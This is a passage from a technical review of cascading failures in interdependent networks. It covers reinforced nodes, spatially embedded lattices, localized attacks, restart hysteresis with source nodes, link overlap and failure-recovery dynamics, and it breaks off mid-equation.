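| 10% | 25.3% | 24% | 1% |
| 15% | 27.7% | 19% | 4% |
| 17.56% | 29.3% | 12.5% | 12.5% (no jump) |

Reinforcing only one node in twenty achieves little. It delays the collapse by less than two percentage points and leaves almost nothing working afterwards. Most of the benefit comes when the fraction of reinforced nodes is close to the bound. Above the bound, the system has no threshold, because some pairs in which both nodes are reinforced survive any damage short of total destruction.

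The upper bound of 0.1756 holds for two fully dependent Erdős–Rényi graphs of any mean degree, and for regular networks and networks with hubs if their mean degree is large. Yuan and colleagues describe it as universal, but sparse networks without hubs can need more. The required share approaches 28.2% when nearly every node has only two links, and 20.1% when nearly every node has five. Networks with pronounced hubs need less, for example 8.6% if their degrees follow a power law with an exponent of 2.7 and every node has at least two links.

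The bound also rises with the number of networks. For n fully dependent Erdős–Rényi graphs it is 1 − e^(1−1/n)/n, which is 35% for three networks and 55% for five. Less backup is needed when dependence is partial. For two networks with k = 4, Yuan and colleagues' formula gives a required share of 6.9% when 80% of the nodes depend on a partner and 1.5% when 65% do. Just above the turning point q_c, the required share grows as the cube of q − q_c.

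They also tested the idea on a map of the United States power grid with 4,941 nodes and a mean degree of 2.7. They lacked data on the network that the grid depends on, so they coupled the grid to artificial networks with a coupling strength of 0.65. When the artificial network had hubs, reinforcing about 2% of the nodes was enough to remove the jump. The test used the grid's real layout but did not model overloads, and each curve came from a single simulation run.

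Letting small clusters function without any backup does not always make the collapse gradual. In *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components*, Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues (2016) drop the giant-component rule and let every cluster of at least s nodes function. With random dependency links, the transition is continuous for s = 2 but already discontinuous for s = 3. The collapse can therefore be abrupt even if a working node only has to belong to a cluster of at least three nodes in each network, rather than to a giant component.

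### Partners at a limited distance

Power lines and data cables mostly connect nearby places, and a computer usually draws its electricity from a nearby substation. Random graphs have no spatial distances, so Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, use two square lattices instead, one laid over the other. Each node has connectivity links to its four nearest neighbours in its own lattice. It also has one partner in the other lattice, chosen at random from the positions at most r steps away horizontally and at most r steps away vertically. The initial damage removes random nodes from A.

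At r = 0 every node depends on the node at the same position. The two lattices have identical links, so B loses the same nodes as A and causes no further failures in A. The pair therefore behaves like a single lattice, whose giant component shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls to 0.593. Outside lattices, *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015) similarly shows that the transition is continuous when the links two networks share dominate those they don't.

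As r grows, the threshold changes direction:

| Greatest distance between partners (r) | Nodes removed at the threshold | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.7% | smooth decline to zero |
| about 8 | 26.2% | change from smooth decline to jump |
| unlimited | 31.7% | jump from 60% of the nodes to zero |

When dependent nodes are at most about eight steps apart, the two networks decline continuously, but they fail after less damage as the distance grows. At longer distances the collapse is abrupt, and the damage the networks can withstand slowly rises again. The most dangerous distance is therefore about eight steps, which is small compared with the whole system.

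The reason is that damage can spread outwards from a hole. Suppose that everything in lattice A on one side of a straight line has failed. A node in B right at the line had half of its possible partners on the failed side, so it survives with probability p/2 rather than p. The probability rises with distance from the line and returns to p at r steps. A square lattice holds together only where more than 59.3% of its nodes are left, so there may be a strip along the line in which B is too thin. Li and colleagues calculate the width of this strip as

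r(2p_c − p)/p, with p_c = 0.593.

If the strip is wider than the typical clusters of connected nodes in it, those clusters break off. Their partners in A fail too, some of them up to r steps further on, and the front advances.

The front moves more easily when the dependency links are longer. In simulations, a straight front could advance at p = 0.738 for r = 8. For r above about 38, it moved through lattices that had no other damage. Estimating this threshold from the width of the strip gives 41, so the simple argument describes the mechanism well.

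Random damage can create a hole about r steps across, whose edge acts as a front even though it isn't straight. For small r, a damaged lattice already contains many holes of that size. Once the fronts can move, they start from all of these holes and may stop anywhere, so the overall decline is gradual. For larger r, no hole is big enough at first, so the system keeps working at a level of damage that would destroy it if a front were present. It collapses when one region happens to be thin enough to fail, because the resulting hole expands until nothing is left. A larger r requires a larger thin region, which is rarer, so the threshold recovers. Li and colleagues note that the threshold also tends to rise with the size of the system, since a larger system is more likely to contain a weak spot.

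*The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* describes a closely similar process in a single lattice, with dependency links between its own nodes, and finds that the jump again appears at r = 8. The collapse starts with a slow cascade that thins out an area about r lattice units across, in a number of steps that grows as r^(2/3) and does not depend on the size of the system. The resulting hole then spreads at a speed proportional to r, so it crosses the system in a time proportional to the system's width divided by r. During the slow stage, each failure causes fewer than one new failure on average, so the cascade would die out if the thinned area did not turn into a spreading hole. In a large lattice this area contains a negligible share of the nodes, so the coming collapse does not show in the size of the giant component.

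When r approaches the width of the system, the first hole covers everything and has no room to spread. The mixed-order jump of random networks then returns, with its square-root approach to the threshold. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes this crossover as gradual. As r grows, the critical holes become more ragged, until failures spread through the entire system at once.

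Di Muro and colleagues found a related pattern on lattices in which small clusters can keep working. There is no transition when dependency links are very short, a continuous decline to zero when they are somewhat longer, and an abrupt decline when they are longer still.

### Local damage that destroys a whole system

An earthquake or an attack may create a hole large enough to spread in a system that has none. Berezin, Bashan and colleagues (2013), in *Spatially localized attacks on interdependent networks*, used almost the same pair of lattices. They thinned both lattices by random removal and let the resulting cascade finish. Then they removed all of A's nodes within a circle and observed whether the damage spread.

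The outcome depends on the mean degree left in the lattices and on the range r of the dependency links. In the region Berezin and colleagues call stable, the damage stays local however large the circle is, provided it does not take up a fixed share of the system. In the unstable region, the lattices collapse without any attack. The region between these is metastable. The system works there until an attack removes a circle above a critical radius, which leaves a hole that grows until it destroys both networks. Berezin and colleagues compare this state to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until a disturbance makes it crystallise.

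The critical radius exists because a small hole covers only a small part of the area where a nearby node's partner could be, so fewer of the nodes around it lose their partners than around a large hole. As the hole grows, its edge becomes straighter, and the share of nodes at the edge that lose their partners approaches one half, as at a straight front. Berezin and colleagues used the overlap of two circles to calculate where the surrounding lattice becomes too thin, and the resulting critical radii agreed closely with their simulations.

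The critical radius does not depend on the size of the system. If a hole of a thousand nodes can destroy a lattice of a million nodes, it can also destroy a lattice of a billion nodes with the same r and mean degree. Random failures would instead have to remove a fixed share of the nodes, which is a thousand times as many in the larger lattice. A system is most sensitive to local damage when r is just above the value where the metastable region begins, because the critical radius is smallest there.

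Placing each node and its partner together does not always remove this danger, because long connectivity links can also cause it. In *Spreading of localized attacks in spatial multiplex networks* (2017), partners share a position or lie close together, but the connectivity links have a characteristic length greater than the node spacing. At the critical size, the damage first spreads at random within a disc whose radius is about that length, then moves outwards until it reaches the edge of the system.

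Berezin and colleagues expect real power grids to be highly susceptible to local attacks, since grids have a mean degree of about 3 and the metastable region covers realistic values. That inference assumes that real grids share the lattice model's strict dependency links as well as its mean degree. With partial dependence or backup near the hole, fewer nodes at the edge would fail, and the front would advance less easily.

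### Does interdependence always sharpen the transition?

Two groups reached seemingly opposite conclusions about spatial networks. Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011) found in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* that the percolation transition in two coupled lattices is continuous and less sharp than in a single lattice. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues found that coupled lattices collapse abruptly however few of their nodes depend on one another, and called them extremely vulnerable.

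Both used square lattices, but with different dependency links. Son and colleagues made each node depend on the node at the same position in the other lattice. They also deleted connectivity links at random from each lattice separately, so the two lattices were no longer identical and failures could pass back and forth. Bashan and colleagues let each dependent node rely on a randomly chosen node anywhere in the other lattice.

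To compare how sharp the transitions were, Son and colleagues measured the exponent β in the relation

S is proportional to (p − p_c)^β,

which describes a continuous transition just above its threshold. For a random graph β is 1, and S falls to zero along a straight line. The smaller β is, the steeper the final drop, and β = 0 would mean a jump. For a single square lattice β is 5/36, or 0.139. For the coupled pair it was 0.172. In three dimensions the values were 0.417 for one lattice and 0.51 for two.

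The pair of lattices is still fragile, even though its transition is less sharp. In this model, interdependence makes the networks fail earlier but not more suddenly. With no nodes removed, the pair needed 57.6% of its links to stay connected, compared with 50% for a single lattice. When each lattice had kept 60% of its links, removing 4% of the nodes destroyed the pair's mutual giant component.

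The result by Bashan and colleagues follows from the same small exponent. At the turning point between a smooth decline and a jump, a single network must respond to further losses just strongly enough that the failures it passes on return at the same strength. In their notation the condition is

p²q·g′(p_c) = 1,

where g(x) is the probability that a remaining node belongs to the giant component when a random share x of a single network is left, and g′ is its slope. In a random graph this slope is finite at the threshold, so a small enough q keeps the feedback weak. In a lattice β is below 1, which makes the slope infinite. However small q is, near the threshold each lost node disconnects so many others that the failures grow as they return. The turning point is therefore at q = 0. At q = 0.5, where two random graphs with a mean degree of 4 have no jump, two lattices collapse while about half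 of the original nodes still work.

The argument holds only if failures spread from the other lattice to random positions. If partners share a position, failures arrive in clusters, often next to nodes that have already failed, so they disconnect fewer others. Each result is therefore correct for its own type of dependency link. Random partners are hard to justify for electricity, because a computer takes it from the local grid, but they are more plausible for control, because a control centre can be far from the stations it controls.

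Grassberger (2015), in *Percolation transitions in the survival of interdependent agents on multiplex networks*, confirmed with a faster algorithm that the transition is continuous in two and three dimensions if all links are short. He also disputed Li and colleagues' account of links of intermediate length and proposed a different one. The type of transition varied so much between the networks he tested that he urged extreme caution in applying results for random graphs to real systems. The newer simulations of dependency links within a single lattice, however, support the picture of a spreading hole.

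Gross and colleagues summarize the spatial results by the lengths of connectivity links and dependency links. The transition is continuous if both are short, and a mixed-order jump if either kind spans the system. If one kind is short and the other has an intermediate length, a spreading hole causes the collapse.

### Long-range links and modules

Few real networks have a single typical link length. In airline networks, for instance, short routes are common and long ones become steadily rarer. Sharabi, Bashan and colleagues (2026), in *Percolation on interdependent one-dimensional long-range networks*, studied this case in the simplest setting, with the nodes of each network arranged along a line. Two nodes at distance r have a connectivity link with probability

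C/r^(1+σ),

where C sets the overall number of links and σ sets how quickly long links become rare. If σ is close to 0, most links are long and the network resembles a random graph. If σ is close to 1, most links join near neighbours. Each node depends on the node at the same position in the other network.

In a finite system, even a continuous transition advances in small jumps, so Sharabi and colleagues measured how the largest jump changed with network size. For σ up to 0.35, the largest jump stayed at 40% to 51% of the nodes, which indicates a discontinuous transition. From σ = 0.4 upward, it shrank as the network grew. At σ = 0.5, it fell from 31% of the nodes in a typical network of about a thousand nodes to 2% in one of about a million. The rule by Gross and colleagues therefore needs refining, because a network can contain links of every length and still decline smoothly if the long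 ones are rare enough.

When Sharabi and colleagues gave each node a random partner instead, the transition was discontinuous for every σ they tested, with a jump of 52% of the nodes at σ = 0.1 and 89% at σ = 0.9. Random partners also made the pair less stable. For σ of 0.5 and above, it needed 9% to 13% more connectivity links than with partners at the same position. This comparison changes only the dependency links, so it isolates the difference between the two sides of the earlier dispute.

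A transition that is continuous in theory can still look abrupt at any size a real network could have. At σ = 0.9 and with partners at the same position, the largest jump shrinks only as N^(−0.05), where N is the number of nodes, so making the network a million times larger only halves the jump.

Infrastructure also tends to form dense clusters, such as cities, with few links between them. In *Two phase transitions in modular multiplex networks*, Kfir-Cohen, Ben Porath and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 of these clusters, or modules, with 10,000 nodes each. Nodes had an average of four links within their module, and each module had about ten links to other modules. Each node again depended on its own copy in the second network.

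In these systems, the modules first lose contact with one another, and later each module collapses internally, at a threshold of 2.4554 divided by the mean degree within a module. The internal collapse is always abrupt because each module is a small pair of random graphs. The separation between modules is smooth if they link only to their neighbours on a grid, as it is for the nodes of two coupled lattices. If modules link to randomly chosen others, the separation is also abrupt, and the system has two jumps.

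In the grid of modules, the modules separate when about 29% of nodes have been removed, according to the formula of Kfir-Cohen and colleagues. The working part of each module still holds 57% of its nodes at that point, but the largest connected cluster shrinks to a single module, or less than 0.01% of the system. The system has failed by the giant-component rule, although more than half of its nodes still belong to a working module. Grassberger made the same objection using the example of a power failure in central Italy that separates the north from the south. The basic model would count this as a catastrophe, but people in Milan and Naples would not mind as long as their local networks kept running.

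## Why restarting takes more than was lost

The basic model of two coupled networks collapses abruptly but has no hysteresis, because it contains no rule for how failed nodes restart. Hysteresis appears when a failed node needs working neighbours to restart.

### Why the basic model has a single curve

To find the mutual giant component after a repair, theorists treat every intact node as switched on and then remove the nodes that lack support, regardless of earlier failures. Under this method, if two networks with a mean degree of 4 collapse after losing 39% of their nodes, restoring one percentage point immediately brings the working part back to 37% of the nodes.

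Lee, Min and Goh (2015), in *Towards real-world complexity*, state that this transition has no hysteresis and occurs at the same mean degree whether links are being added or removed. Baxter, Cellai and colleagues (2016), in *A unified approach to percolation processes on multiplex networks*, likewise find that activating nodes and pruning them lead to the same giant cluster in this model. Both papers assume that a group of nodes works as soon as its links are in place.

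Buldyrev and colleagues note that x = y = 0, the state in which nothing works, also solves their equations at every level of damage. If a power grid and its control network were fully repaired but completely switched off, the computers would need electricity from the power stations, which would need instructions from the computers, so neither could start. The basic model never reaches this state in an intact system because it always begins with the nodes switched on. Its networks would therefore recover at the collapse threshold if intact nodes are assumed to start on, and never if they are assumed to start off.

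### Source nodes and two procedures

Min and Goh (2014), in *Multiple resource demands and viability in multiplex networks*, studied the cases between these extremes. A multiplex network has one set of nodes and several sets of links. Merging each pair of partners in interdependent networks into one node produces a network of this kind. In their model, every node needs one resource from each set of links, such as electricity from one set and data from another.

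A share ρ of the nodes, chosen at random, are sources, which work without support and produce both resources. Any other node is viable, meaning that it can work, if in each network a path of viable nodes connects it to a source. Nodes that are not viable don't pass resources on. V is the share of nodes that are viable.

Min and Goh find the viable nodes with two procedures:

- Switching off begins with every node working. It repeatedly turns off the nodes that have lost their path to a source in either network.
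- Switching on begins with only the sources working. It repeatedly turns on the nodes that have at least one working neighbour in each network.

The first procedure describes damage to a running system, and the second describes a black start, which is grid engineers' term for a restart after a complete shutdown. Every node that the second procedure turns on would also survive the first, but some nodes that survive the first may stay off in the second.

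Two sites that keep each other running may be unable to restart after a shutdown. Suppose sites X and Y each need both electricity and data. X has a power line from a source, but its only data cable comes from Y. Y has a data cable from a source, but its only power line comes from X. The sites can supply each other while both are running. After both shut down, X cannot start without data from Y, and Y cannot start without electricity from X, so neither can restart even though every power line and data cable is intact.

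The model counts every cluster that contains a source, including small islands, so Grassberger's objection to the giant-component rule does not apply. A collapse means that most nodes have lost their supply. But the model assumes sources have unlimited capacity, so one source could supply the whole network. It also leaves out overloads, which can obstruct a restart too.

### One equation with two stable solutions

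A random node is a source with probability ρ. If it is not, it needs at least one link to a viable node in each network. For two Erdős–Rényi graphs with the same mean degree z, the probability of having such a link in one network is 1 − e^(−zV), by the argument already used for a single network. Both networks must provide one, so

V = ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − e^(−zV))².

Without sources this is the equation for the mutual giant component of two undamaged networks.

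Both procedures end at a solution of this equation, one approaching from below and the other from above. For ρ = 0.04 and z = 2.5, inserting V = 4% on the right-hand side gives 4.9%, inserting that gives 5.3%, and the values settle at about 6%. Starting from V = 100% gives 85%, then 78%, and the values settle at 68%. The same network, with the same sources and links, can therefore have 6% or 68% of its nodes working.

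A third solution lies between these two, at 26%, but it is unstable. Min and Goh picture V as moving downhill in a landscape with two valleys, with this solution at the top of the hill between them. If V starts above 26%, it settles at the higher of the other two solutions, and if it starts below 26%, it settles at the lower one.

For ρ = 0.04, the two valleys coexist only between z = 2.35 and z = 2.88. At the collapse threshold of 2.35, V drops from 47% to 5%. If crews then restore links, V stays low until z reaches the restart threshold of 2.88, where it jumps from 9% to 83%.

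### Recovery with four links per node

Suppose that both networks have a mean degree of 4 when intact, and that damage removes the same random share of links from each. Solving the equation for different shares of source nodes gives:

| Source nodes (ρ) | Collapse threshold (z) | Links lost at collapse | Working share before and after collapse | Restart threshold (z) | Links still missing at restart |
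|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.23 | 44.3% | 39%, 18% | 2.25 | 43.8% |
| 4% | 2.35 | 41.1% | 47%, 5% | 2.88 | 28.0% |
| 2% | 2.41 | 39.8% | 49%, 2% | 3.87 | 3.3% |
| 1% | 2.43 | 39.2% | 50%, 1% | 5.30 | full repair is not enough |

(The percentages of links also hold for random removal of nodes, if the damage hits sources in the same proportion and V refers to the remaining nodes.)

When 4% of the nodes are sources, the system fails after losing 41% of its links and restarts once repairs reduce the loss to 28%. With 2% sources, crews must replace nearly every lost link to restart it. With 1%, only 1.2% of the nodes work even after every link is restored, while 96% would work in an identical system that had never shut down. Repairing every link is enough to restart the system only if at least about 1.9% of the nodes are sources.

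The collapse threshold hardly depends on the number of sources, but the restart threshold depends on it strongly. An approximation shows why. When V is small, 1 − e^(−zV) is close to zV, and the equation becomes

V ≈ ρ + z²V².

This quadratic equation has a solution only if 4ρz² is at most 1. The failed state therefore disappears at

z ≈ 1/(2√ρ).

Cutting the number of sources to a quarter doubles the mean degree needed for a restart. The exact thresholds are somewhat higher than the approximate ones, for example 5.30 rather than 5 at ρ = 0.01. At the approximate threshold V equals 2ρ, so a failed system has only about twice as many working nodes as sources, and an operator would see little progress before the restart.

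The term z²V² arises because a node needs a working neighbour in each network to switch on. With 1% sources and four links per node in each network, about 4% of the other nodes have a source as a neighbour in a given network, but only about 0.15% have one in both. The first round therefore switches on very few nodes, and later rounds switch on even fewer.

This weakness barely shows while the network is running. With four links per node, reducing the sources from 4% to 1% of the nodes lowers the working share only from 95.9% to 95.7%, but it raises the restart threshold from 2.88 to 5.30. If the model is right, an operator cannot tell from how well a system is running whether it could restart.

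### Enough sources remove both the jump and the loop

At either threshold, the curve of the right-hand side touches the diagonal. With u = zV, the conditions for touching combine into

ρ/(1 − ρ) = (1 − e^(−u))(e^(−u)(1 + 2u) − 1).

The right-hand side is zero at u = 0, rises to a maximum at u = ln 2 and returns to zero at u = 1.2564. When the left-hand side is below the maximum, two values of u satisfy the equation. The smaller one gives the restart threshold and the larger one the collapse threshold. As ρ approaches zero, the larger value approaches 1.2564 and the collapse threshold approaches 2.4554, its value in the basic model. The smaller value approaches zero, and the restart threshold grows without limit. Lee and colleagues describe the same limit for the switching-on procedure, which gives V = 0 at every mean degree.

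The maximum is (2 ln 2 − 1)/4, or 0.0966, which corresponds to

ρ_c = (2 ln 2 − 1)/(2 ln 2 + 3) = 0.088.

When 8.8% of the nodes are sources, the two thresholds merge at z = 2.193. Above that share, the equation has only one solution for every z, so the working part shrinks smoothly as links fail and grows back along the same curve. Just above 8.8%, the decline is still steep, and an operator might not be able to tell it from a jump.

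A single network with sources has neither a jump nor a loop. Its equation is

V = ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − e^(−zV)).

Without the square, the right-hand side starts above the diagonal at V = 0 and bends downwards everywhere, so it crosses the diagonal exactly once. One working neighbour is then enough to start a node. Nodes switch on outwards from the sources, along every path that would keep them running, so a deadlock like the one between sites X and Y cannot occur.

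With more networks, more sources are needed. For n networks the square becomes an n-th power, and the critical share of sources rises to 16% for three networks and 25% for five. (These figures follow from the equation. The general formula that Min and Goh print for the critical share actually gives V at the critical point.)

Sources that supply only one resource help less. If a share ρ of the nodes produces electricity and an independently chosen share ρ produces data, the equation becomes

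V = [ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − e^(−zV))]².

This has the same form as the equation for reinforced nodes, so the critical share is again 17.6%. Min and Goh give 34.7%, but that value does not satisfy their equation. For k = 4, a fully repaired system restarts only if at least 7.0% of the nodes produce electricity and 7.0% produce data. If each source produces both, the minimum is 1.9%. If there are too few reinforced nodes to prevent an abrupt collapse, the restart problem would thus remain too.

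Min and Goh recommend more sources or denser networks. A running system denser than z = 2.4554 keeps working however small the share of sources becomes, as long as some remain. Below that density, losing sources can by itself cause a collapse. At z = 2.4, the system fails when the source share falls below 2.3% and restarts only when the share reaches 6.5%.

Denser networks also restart more easily, and adding links to just one of the two can be enough. If one network has a mean degree of 8 instead of 4, the fully repaired system does restart when 1% of nodes are sources. *Weak percolation on multiplex networks* (Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues, 2013) includes the same switching-on procedure and shows that the critical share of sources is highest when the two mean degrees are equal. This share falls to zero as one network becomes very dense, because almost every node then has a working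 neighbour in that network and only the other network limits the restart.

### How much more is "far more"?

Min and Goh conclude that a collapsed system needs far more links to recover than it had when it collapsed. The apparent size of the difference depends on what the repair is compared with. With k = 4 and 4% sources, crews must restore 13% of the original links. If the final loss before the collapse was 0.1% of the links, the repair is 130 times as large as that loss. If the final loss was a single cable, the ratio would be enormous, but it would be a poor measure of the system.

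The repair is modest compared with the total damage. The system had lost 41% of its links by the time it collapsed, so restoring 13% replaces just under a third of them. The share of lost links that must be restored is about nine tenths when 2% of the nodes are sources, and about one eightieth when 8% are. A restart requires more links than the damage removed only when fewer than 1.9% of the nodes are sources. More nodes also work after the restart than just before the collapse. In the example with 4% sources, the figures are 83% and 47%.

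The gap between the two thresholds is a more useful measure than either ratio, but it applies only if the restart spreads node by node from the permanent sources. If crews could switch on a large connected group of nodes at once, those nodes would support each other from the start, as they did before the shutdown. If crews switched on every intact node at once, the system would restart at the collapse threshold and the hysteresis loop would disappear.

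A much smaller intervention can also restart the system. Crews can temporarily turn some additional, randomly chosen nodes into sources by giving them generators and satellite links. While this equipment is running, the system has the lower restart threshold of a system with that larger share of sources. Once most nodes are working, the crews can remove the equipment, and the system stays on the upper branch. With k = 4 and 1% permanent sources, the fully repaired system needs temporary sources at only another 0.9% of the nodes to restart. With 4% permanent sources, another 3% would lower the restart threshold from 2.88 to 2.35, the collapse threshold.

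These figures follow from the model's equation and share its weaknesses. In the model, a few generators can restart everything only because each source has unlimited capacity. Min and Goh list limited capacity and non-random placement of sources as open problems. The calculation does show that the hysteresis comes from a shortage of starting points, and that temporary sources can overcome this shortage more efficiently than extra links can.

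Research on other kinds of networks has reached a similar conclusion. *A complex network perspective on brain disease* (2025), a review, says that restoring a damaged network's structure is in general not enough to restore its function if its state depends on its past. It cites work by Sanhedrai and colleagues in which controlling a few nodes removes the inactive state. Whether a small intervention is enough depends on the network. According to *Reviving networked multi-dimensional dynamical systems* (2025), an earlier method for predicting this assumed an infinitely large network with almost no short loops and a constant intervention. The paper proposes a method for finite networks whose nodes have several changing properties. These models describe activity that varies continuously, so their numerical results do not apply to viability.

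### When neighbours alone are enough

The results so far depend on the rule that a working node must have a path to a source. The weak percolation models of Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues replace this with a local rule: a node works if it has at least one working neighbour in each network. Some nodes, called invulnerable or seed nodes, need no support and correspond to Min and Goh's sources.

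The two rules are equivalent for switching on, because activity can only spread outwards from the sources. Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues find the same critical point, at 8.8% sources and a mean degree of 2.193. The rules differ for switching off, because under the local rule two nodes joined by a data cable can count as each other's data supply even if neither is connected to a data source. Such a pair survives damage but could never start by itself.

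This mutual support removes the abrupt collapse in a pair of networks. Consider a node at the end of a data cable whose other end is working. The cable already meets the node's need for data, so it only has to find a working neighbour in the power network. If Z is the probability that such a node works, then

Z = 1 − (1 − ρ)e^(−zZ).

This has the same form as the equation for a single network, with no square, and its solution changes smoothly. Without invulnerable nodes, the giant working cluster shrinks to zero at z = 1, the threshold of a single network, rather than disappearing abruptly at 2.4554. According to Baxter, da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Exotic Critical Behavior of Weak Multiplex Percolation*, it shrinks in proportion to the square of the distance from the threshold, whereas the giant cluster in a single network shrinks in direct proportion to that distance.

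The difference between failing and restarting is nevertheless larger than in Min and Goh's model. With k = 4 and 4% sources, losing half the links leaves z = 2. Under the local rule, 66% of the nodes in a running system would still work, but only 5% would start after a complete shutdown. The number of working nodes declines without a jump as links are lost, but it still jumps at z = 2.88 during a restart. A system can therefore be hard to restart even if it fails gradually, and the basic model shows that a system can also collapse abruptly without being hard to restart.

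With three networks, switching off under the local rule also becomes abrupt. A node reached through one network now needs support from two others, so the squared term returns and Z satisfies the same equation as V in Min and Goh's two-network model. In networks with hubs, this jump persists until the exponent of the degree distribution falls to the extreme value of 1.5.

The appropriate rule depends on the resource. Two substations cannot supply each other with electricity if neither is connected to a generator, so the rule for a power grid must require a path to a source. The local rule better suits something that neighbours can sustain between them, such as participation in a social movement, one of the applications Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues suggest.

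### When the two networks share links

These calculations all assume that the links of the two networks are unrelated. In practice, a data cable may follow a power line, so the same two places are linked in both networks. A working node can then supply its neighbour with both resources at once and start it without help from other nodes, which avoids the main obstacle to a restart.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Link overlap, viability, and mutual percolation in multiplex networks*, derive separate equations for switching on and switching off in this case. If z_o is the mean number of overlapping links per node and z now counts only the other links in each network, switching on ends at the lowest solution of

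V = ρ + (1 − ρ)[1 − e^(−z_o·V) + e^(−z_o·V)(1 − e^(−zV))²].

The first two terms in the square brackets give the probability that a node has an overlapping link to a working node. For small V, this probability is proportional to V rather than V², so a little overlap has a large effect. If one link in ten overlaps in the k = 4 example, and damage cuts an overlapping link in both networks together, the system with 1% sources restarts when about 6% of the links are still missing. Without overlap, it does not restart even after full repair.

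Overlap helps a running system in a different way. Nodes joined by overlapping links either all work or all fail, so Min and colleagues treat each such cluster as a single "supernode". In a running system, one member may receive electricity from outside the cluster and another may receive data, and together they supply the whole cluster. During a restart, at least one member must first have both resources, so separate members can't each supply one. Overlap therefore doesn't remove the difference between failing and restarting. Depending on the numbers of overlapping and other links, Min and colleagues find hysteresis loops with jumps in both directions, with no jumps, or with a jump in one direction and a smooth change in the other.

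In the basic model, the transition is continuous when overlap is complete, as it is for two identical lattices. The effect of partial overlap was controversial for a time. *The structure and dynamics of multilayer networks* (2014), a review, reports that several groups disagreed about whether the jump would disappear above some share of overlapping links or persist as long as any links did not overlap.

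Min and colleagues traced the disagreement to the two procedures. The equations that predicted a disappearing jump followed the switching-on rule, which leaves out clusters whose members receive their support at different nodes. The switching-off equations describe the mutual giant component correctly and give a jump at every overlap below 100%. As the overlap rises from zero to 100%, the collapse threshold falls from 2.455 to 1 and the jump shrinks from 51% of the nodes to nothing. Baxter, Bianconi and colleagues (2016), in *Correlated Edge Overlaps in Multiplex Networks*, confirmed with a simpler calculation that the jump persists. They also found that the mutual giant component can emerge in several successive jumps if the number of overlapping links at a node is correlated with its number of other links.

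Losing overlapping links also does the most damage. In simulations by Min and colleagues, removing them broke up the system much sooner than removing the same number of other links. Cutting an overlapping link in only one of the two networks did almost as much harm as cutting it in both, because the link left in the other network can't deliver everything a node needs.

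## Repair while the networks are still failing

In the models described so far, failures stop before repairs start. In practice, nodes keep failing while crews work, and crews often start before a cascade has ended. In models where failure and repair happen at the same time, hysteresis can arise in a single network, and the way repairs are divided between two networks affects how many repairs are needed.

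### Two stable states in one network

*Multiple tipping points and optimal repairing in interacting networks* (Majdandzic, Braunstein and colleagues, 2016) models two coupled networks whose nodes continually fail and recover. It extends an earlier model of a single network, in which a node can fail in two ways. An internal failure is a fault in the node itself and occurs at random at a rate p per unit of time (here p is not the surviving fraction). An external failure can occur only while the node has m or fewer working neighbours, and r measures how likely it is under that condition. Nodes recover from an internal failure after a time τ, set to 100 in simulations, and from an external failure after one time unit, because a physical fault usually takes longer to repair than a lack of support.

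A node is internally failed if a fault has struck it within the last τ time units. The chance that none has is e^(−pτ), so the internally failed share of the nodes is

p* = 1 − e^(−pτ).

(The 2015 preprint of the same paper prints p* = e^(−pτ), which would mean that every node has failed when the fault rate is zero.)

Let a be the share of nodes that have failed for either reason. A node works if it has escaped both kinds of failure. Treating them as independent gives

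1 − a = (1 − p*)(1 − r·F(a)),

where F(a) is the probability that a node has at most m working neighbours. If every node has k neighbours, F(a) is the sum of C(k, j)(1 − a)^j·a^(k−j) over j from 0 to m, where C(k, j) counts the ways to choose j of the k neighbours.

With k = 16, m = 8 and r = 0.6, the values that Majdandzic and colleagues use for two networks, a node is at risk once at least half of its neighbours have failed. The chance of this, F, is 0.7% when the share of failed nodes, a, is 20%, but 28% at a = 40% and 86% at a = 60%. Because F rises so steeply over this range, the equation can have two stable solutions. At p* = 25%, one solution has 73% of nodes working and few nodes short of support. The other has 32% working, with nearly every node short of support and most kept down by external failures.

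Solving the equation for other values of p* gives the whole hysteresis loop, which here occurs in a single network. When internal faults reach 28.2% of the nodes, the working share drops from 64% to 30%. Crews then have to reduce the internally failed share to 17.5% before the working share jumps back, from 41% to 82%.

In the viability model, one working neighbour was enough to start a node, and a single network had no hysteresis loop. Here a node needs nine working neighbours to be out of danger. If m is 0, one is again enough and F becomes a^k. The equation then has only one solution for any r below 1, so the loop disappears. Hysteresis therefore occurs only if nodes need several working neighbours at once, but those neighbours can all be in the same network.

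The models also differ in how a restart begins. In the viability model, it begins from permanent source nodes. In this model, nodes with too little support repeatedly recover for a while before failing again, and they support their neighbours while they are working. If r were 1, these brief recoveries would not occur, and a network that had failed completely would stay down however many faults crews repaired.

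### Chance, timing and distance

A small network can switch between its two states without any change in conditions. In simulations of 100 nodes with ten neighbours each, the share of working nodes flipped repeatedly between about 70% and 14%. When a failed network is near its restart threshold, a slight, brief chance drop in external failures is enough to start a general recovery, and a run of extra faults can bring the network down again. The average time between flips grows exponentially with the number of nodes, so a large network stays in the state its history has put it in.

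The timing of recovery matters as well as its average speed. *Non-Markovian recovery makes complex networks more resilient against large-scale failures* (2019) compares nodes that recover after a fixed delay with nodes that recover at a constant random rate, and finds that the fixed delay makes networks more resilient to large-scale failures. *Failure-recovery model with competition between failures in complex networks* (2016) uses random rates for all processes and finds that some settings produce hysteresis and others produce oscillations, in which the network repeatedly fails and recovers. Unlike the chance flips of a small network, these oscillations also occur in large networks.

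Short links nearly remove the hysteresis loop. *Impact of embedding on predictability of failure-recovery dynamics in networks* (2016) compares a square lattice with the prediction for a network whose nodes mix at random. The region of the phase diagram where two states coexist is about 200 times smaller for the lattice. On the lattice, two states coexist only if external failures spread very readily and the internal failure rate falls within a narrow range. Replacing the short links with longer ones enlarges the region again. A formula for random networks could therefore greatly overstate the hysteresis of a network whose links are all short.

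### Two networks and four states

With two networks, Majdandzic and colleagues give every node in A one randomly chosen partner in B and add a third way to fail. A node whose partner is down may fail too, but need not. The parameter r_d measures how likely this is, and the node recovers from such a failure after one time unit. If a_A and a_B are the failed shares of the two networks, the equations become

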